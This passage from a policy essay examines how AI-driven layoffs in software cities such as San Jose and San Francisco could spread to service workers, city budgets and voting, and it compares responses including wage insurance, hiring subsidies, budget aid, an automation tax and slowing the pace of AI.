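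A software city's public finances depend heavily on a small number of high earners. In the earlier example, the departure of 10,000 engineers cut sales tax revenue by $18 million a year. If each had also paid $12,000 a year in state income tax, the total loss would be $138 million a year, enough to employ about 1,400 teachers, bus drivers and other public employees at $100,000 each. The state would bear most of the loss at first, but it would probably pass some of it on to cities and schools.

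Economic hardship may also make people identify more strongly with their nation or ethnic group, and politicians can exploit this. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Frey and colleagues point out that Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign. A waiter who loses work because engineers stop eating out sees only empty tables, and so has even less reason to blame AI.

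Anelli and colleagues found that left-wing parties gained no votes from automation, even though these parties promise to compensate people who lose from economic change. The researchers suggest that voters doubted governments could afford the promises, that the main parties' economic policies had become too similar, and that weaker unions no longer tied workers to the left.

Fear of losing a job may change votes more than losing one does. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) describes research by Kurer in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Workers who lost or left routine jobs tended to support left-wing parties but were 6 to 15 percent more likely not to vote. Those who kept their routine jobs were more likely to turn to the populist right. In a British sample, 64.5 percent of routine workers stayed in routine work and only 3.4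 percent became unemployed, because employers mostly reduced hiring. If AI firms also cut jobs by hiring fewer junior staff, engineers who still have jobs could drive much of the political reaction.

### Would software cities react the same way?

Muro and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and that those 62 hold 75 percent of the group's population. They caution that the pattern reflects which occupations cluster in big cities and is not evidence that fear of AI changes votes.

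Other recent studies of AI and politics have the same limit. Muro and colleagues cite Bloom and Makridis, who found in 2026 that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI and to work in exposed jobs. They also cite a 2025 study by Antoniades and colleagues, which found that counties with more demand for AI skills in job advertisements vote more Democratic, and that AI adoption creates jobs, attracts educated workers and benefits Democrats. That study covers AI hiring, and no one has yet measured how people vote after AI takes their jobs.

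San Jose's congressional districts are safely Democratic, and Chinese imports changed the winning party mainly in competitive districts. Non-Hispanic whites are also a minority in Santa Clara County. If the racial split in the China shock results is real, layoffs there would help left-wing Democrats at the expense of moderates, and Republicans would gain little.

National elections could be more sensitive to AI layoffs in Arizona and Georgia, two highly exposed swing states. A one-point shift, like those in the American studies, could decide a close contest there. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania are only moderately exposed.

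Factory towns may also be a poor guide because their losses were so concentrated. Autor and colleagues suggest that this concentration set trade's political effects apart from those of technology, which affected both wealthy professional cities and factory towns. Exposure to AI is more evenly spread than exposure to imports was, so residents of a software city may feel less abandoned by the rest of the country. The robot studies weaken this argument, though, because they found that a technology affected votes too.

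### Two forecasts of the reaction

Abrahams and Levy, who predicted that graduates would move to places like Rochester and Savannah, also expect AI job losses to reduce political polarisation. In the summary that Jayakumar reproduces, they attribute this to where affected people move and what their politics are, and say it depends on government successfully moderating the pace of change.

Migration alone would have little effect on votes. In the earlier example, an average of 15,700 displaced workers moved to each destination city. If 70 percent of those who moved to Milwaukee voted, and 70 percent of those voters chose Democrats, the party would gain about 4,400 votes net, a fifth of Trump's 2016 margin in Wisconsin. The cities they left would hardly change either. A city with a million voters, 70 percent of them Democratic, would still be 69.8 percent Democratic after 30,000 voters left,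 even if three quarters of those who left were Democrats. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how displaced people's opinions change, which is harder to predict.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads the research behind the American AI Jobs Risk Index at Tufts, expects displaced professionals to react much more forcefully than the Rust Belt voters who helped elect Trump. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) reports his reasoning that these professionals "know their congressman's phone number" and are good at writing, data analysis and marketing.

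Both forecasts could come true, because forceful activism does not have to push the parties further apart. If displaced accountants in Republican suburbs and programmers in Democratic cities wanted the same protections, the two parties might compete to offer them, much as members of both parties in import-exposed districts voted for protectionist bills. A sudden wave of layoffs would make this less likely, because it would strain public budgets the most and give voters the least time to find new work.

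Professionals' advantages may weaken the longer they are unemployed. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots left people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. The people in their study were mostly less educated than software engineers, so the same may not happen in San Jose. Engineers who found equally good work in Texas would also have little reason to campaign for help in California.

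Service workers have fewer ways to apply political pressure. Jacobs and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to automation reduces political engagement among lower-paid workers, except where unions are strong. Many restaurant and cleaning workers in California can't vote because they are not citizens. Policies that professionals campaign for could therefore help engineers first, and waiters only through engineers' spending.

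### What job fears have changed in AI policy so far

Digital Planet found that the states most at risk of AI job losses legislate about four times as much on AI as the safest states. This figure is often cited as evidence that job fears already drive AI policy, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because none of the bills it counts are defined by a connection to layoffs. In its appendix, Digital Planet defines AI legislation as bills that regulate state agencies' use of AI, regulate automated decisions (particularly in benefits and human services), or create a chief AI officer.

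The states at the top of the list, such as Massachusetts and Washington, are also rich and have large technology industries, so their legislators would probably pass more technology bills even if no one feared for their job. The District of Columbia, where the largest share of jobs is at risk, had no AI legislation.

The Fletcher School describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband grants from states that went ahead with them. Striking down the kind of law that Digital Planet counted would have little effect on a waiter's job prospects, since those laws don't affect whether a software firm replaces its engineers. The order could matter more if a state later tried to tax or limit automation.

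The other figure comes from local votes in the 2026 midterms. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development. Electricity use, water use and the cost of living dominated those campaigns. Job fears contributed to the general mood, but voters can reject a data centre to keep their power bills down without having a view on whether AI should write software.

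Polls are just as hard to interpret. Muro and colleagues cite an Annenberg survey from spring 2026 that found demand for AI regulation in both parties, with more support for intervention among Democrats. Supporters may be worried about jobs, safety or fraud, each of which would need different laws. In February, Data for Progress found that 48 percent of likely voters were favourable to AI and 46 percent unfavourable.

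Fear of losing jobs to AI has also spread faster than the recorded losses. Employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts announced through October 2026, about 20 percent of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Only 1,265 of the AI-attributed cuts came in October. All 121,401 together equal about half of 1 percent of the jobs Americans lose to layoffs and closures in an ordinary ten months. Even if employers understate AI's role, most people who worry about it have not lost a job to it. Public concern could therefore grow quickly if large layoffs began.

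Local votes against data centres may slow job losses, even where voters were thinking of their electricity bills. J.P. Morgan's Stephanie Aliaga expects longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays, although she notes that earlier efforts to slow construction were temporary or struggled to advance. If computing power stays scarce and expensive, replacing people will be less profitable for firms. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe a similar possibility, in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on jobs manageable.

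### Cities that sell AI and lose jobs to it

San Francisco has an interest in both sides of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and sell to employers everywhere, while the city's other tech firms have been cutting staff. A slower spread of AI would protect the jobs of some of the city's engineers, and of the waiters who serve them, but it would reduce the income of the companies that now attract most of the investment. Durham would get the same protection and lose much less, because it has no AI company of that size.

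San Francisco residents have different interests in the AI boom. AI employees and homeowners gain from it, and the city gets more tax revenue. A waiter who rents gets some extra customers but also pays higher rent, and might do better with a smaller AI industry and more of the old software jobs. The city government, however, depends on the growing AI industry.

Digital Planet projects that California will lose more jobs to AI than any other state, but California also taxes the pay and share sales of people who work at AI companies. If a state measure drove those companies away, California would lose that revenue without stopping the layoffs, because a firm in San Jose could buy the same AI from Texas. California therefore has a reason to prefer national rules, which are harder to avoid, over its own.

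A federal stake in AI companies would give the government some of their profits. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reported in June that policymakers in Washington were exploring the idea. The amounts would be modest at first. A 10 percent stake in a company that earned $50 billion a year would bring in at most $5 billion, or about $15 per American. If that money were spread evenly across the country, hardly any of it would reach the cities that had lost the most jobs.

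### Which responses would help service workers

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify waiting. Economists at Goldman Sachs, however, say that no wave of AI layoffs has arrived and expect a larger impact only after 2027, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the fears as a hoax. Programmes that pay only when people lose jobs or income partly avoid this dispute, because they cost little if the layoffs never come.

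**Layoff reporting.** The Fletcher School recommends that governments require companies to disclose how AI affects their workforce. This could give a city time to prepare, because most service job losses come a year or more after the tech cuts, though it would not directly save any restaurant jobs. The data would need to include headcounts by occupation, since layoff reports alone would miss employers that stop hiring. Companies can also misreport the cause. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and a firm that feared a tax or bad publicity would have reason to hide AI's role in its layoffs.

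**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. The Fletcher School recommends it for workers whom AI displaces. If 10,000 engineers each lost $60,000 a year because their new local jobs paid half as much, they would cut local service spending by $300 million under the earlier assumptions. That would eliminate 3,000 service jobs before any later rounds of losses. Insurance that covered half of the lost pay would cost $300 million a year and save 1,500 of those jobs. With a cap of $10,000 per person, it would cost $100 million a year and save 500.

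The rules on who qualifies matter more to service workers than the rate. A programme that covers only workers whom AI replaced excludes a waiter whose restaurant closed because its customers lost their jobs. The waiter would qualify only if the programme covered everyone laid off in a hard-hit area, whatever the cause.

Governments can subsidize hiring in hard-hit places. Some employers will collect the money for people they would have hired anyway, so the cost per added job depends on how many of the jobs are new. The table compares what $300 million a year could do, counting only first-round effects. Its assumptions about new jobs are guesses.

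| Use of $300 million a year | Jobs saved or added |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance for 10,000 engineers | 1,500 |
| $10,000 subsidies for service jobs, if one in four is new | 7,500 |
| $10,000 subsidies for service jobs, if one in ten is new | 3,000 |
| Aid to city and state budgets, at $100,000 per public job | 3,000 |

Subsidies may cost more per new job than they appear to, even though employers still pay most of the wage. A subsidised café may take customers from the café next door, so few of the subsidised jobs would be new. Displaced engineers could also apply for these jobs, although a programme could limit the subsidy to low-paid workers. Wage insurance does much less for waiters per dollar because its main purpose is to protect the incomes of people who change jobs.

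**Aid to city budgets.** Federal grants could replace lost tax revenue, so that cities don't have to lay off teachers and bus drivers while restaurants are also cutting jobs. The money would come from outside the area, as software sales once did, and public employees would spend part of their pay at local businesses. If competition for shrinking budgets is one reason job losses divide voters, this aid might also reduce the political damage, though none of the studies tested that. But the aid could continue long after a temporary slump, or let a city put off cuts it would have to make anyway.

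**Unemployment benefits.** Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, cited by Jacobs and colleagues, found that rising unemployment did not increase support for populist parties in European countries with generous benefits and strong job protection. Where both were weak, the far right gained. Benefits also replace a larger share of pay for waiters than for engineers. California's maximum benefit replaces nearly 60 percent of the take-home pay of a waiter who earned $40,000 a year after tax, compared with about a fifth of the engineer's. Jane Gingrich, also cited by Jacobs and colleagues, warns that compensation may calm voters less after automation than it did after globalisation, because people lose status as well as income.

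**Training.** Associated Press' *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs amid AI boom* (2026) describes RAISE US, which works with states, including Connecticut, and has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. That is about $54 for each of the 9.3 million workers at risk in Digital Planet's middle scenario, so it can reach only a small fraction of them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said this year that the retraining the government promised factory workers after the North American trade deal of the 1990s "didn't work" because it was badly set up. Training would help waiters most if it led to jobs in nursing and teaching, which grew in former factory towns.

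A tax on automation can help service workers by preventing some layoffs or by raising money for those workers. In the earlier ten-firm example, the right tax was $31,500 a year per automated job. An employer that saved $70,000 by replacing an engineer would still automate the job, because it would gain $38,500 after the tax. An employer that saved only $20,000 would keep the engineer, which would also preserve about 0.75 service jobs. If firms automated 10,000 jobs despite the tax, it would raise $315 million a year. Paid out in the same city, that money would support about 2,000 of the 7,500 service jobs that the engineers' pay had supported.

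A national tax would probably send much of the money away from the places losing jobs, unless the law tied payments to local job losses. It would also be hard to collect, because governments would have to decide which unfilled jobs AI had replaced, and it would discourage uses of AI that lower prices for everyone, including waiters. A transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams would also require governments to decide which jobs AI had replaced.

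**Limits on the pace of AI.** Slower change would reduce the years service workers spend without work, even if the same number of jobs eventually disappeared. Suppose lost spending eventually eliminates 9,600 service jobs in the million-job city. If the losses build up evenly over five years, workers lose 72,000 years of work in the first decade, compared with 48,000 if they build up evenly over ten. The slower path also means losing 960 jobs a year instead of 1,920, so employers could make more of the cuts by not replacing staff who leave.

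Delay also postpones gains such as cheaper services and new kinds of work, and some of those gains would create service jobs. A limit imposed by one state alone would mostly protect jobs only until customers switched to software firms elsewhere. Abrahams and Levy's condition that government must moderate the pace of change is therefore hardest to meet in the places with the most to lose, because San Jose can't set the pace by itself and San Francisco's economy depends on speeding it up.
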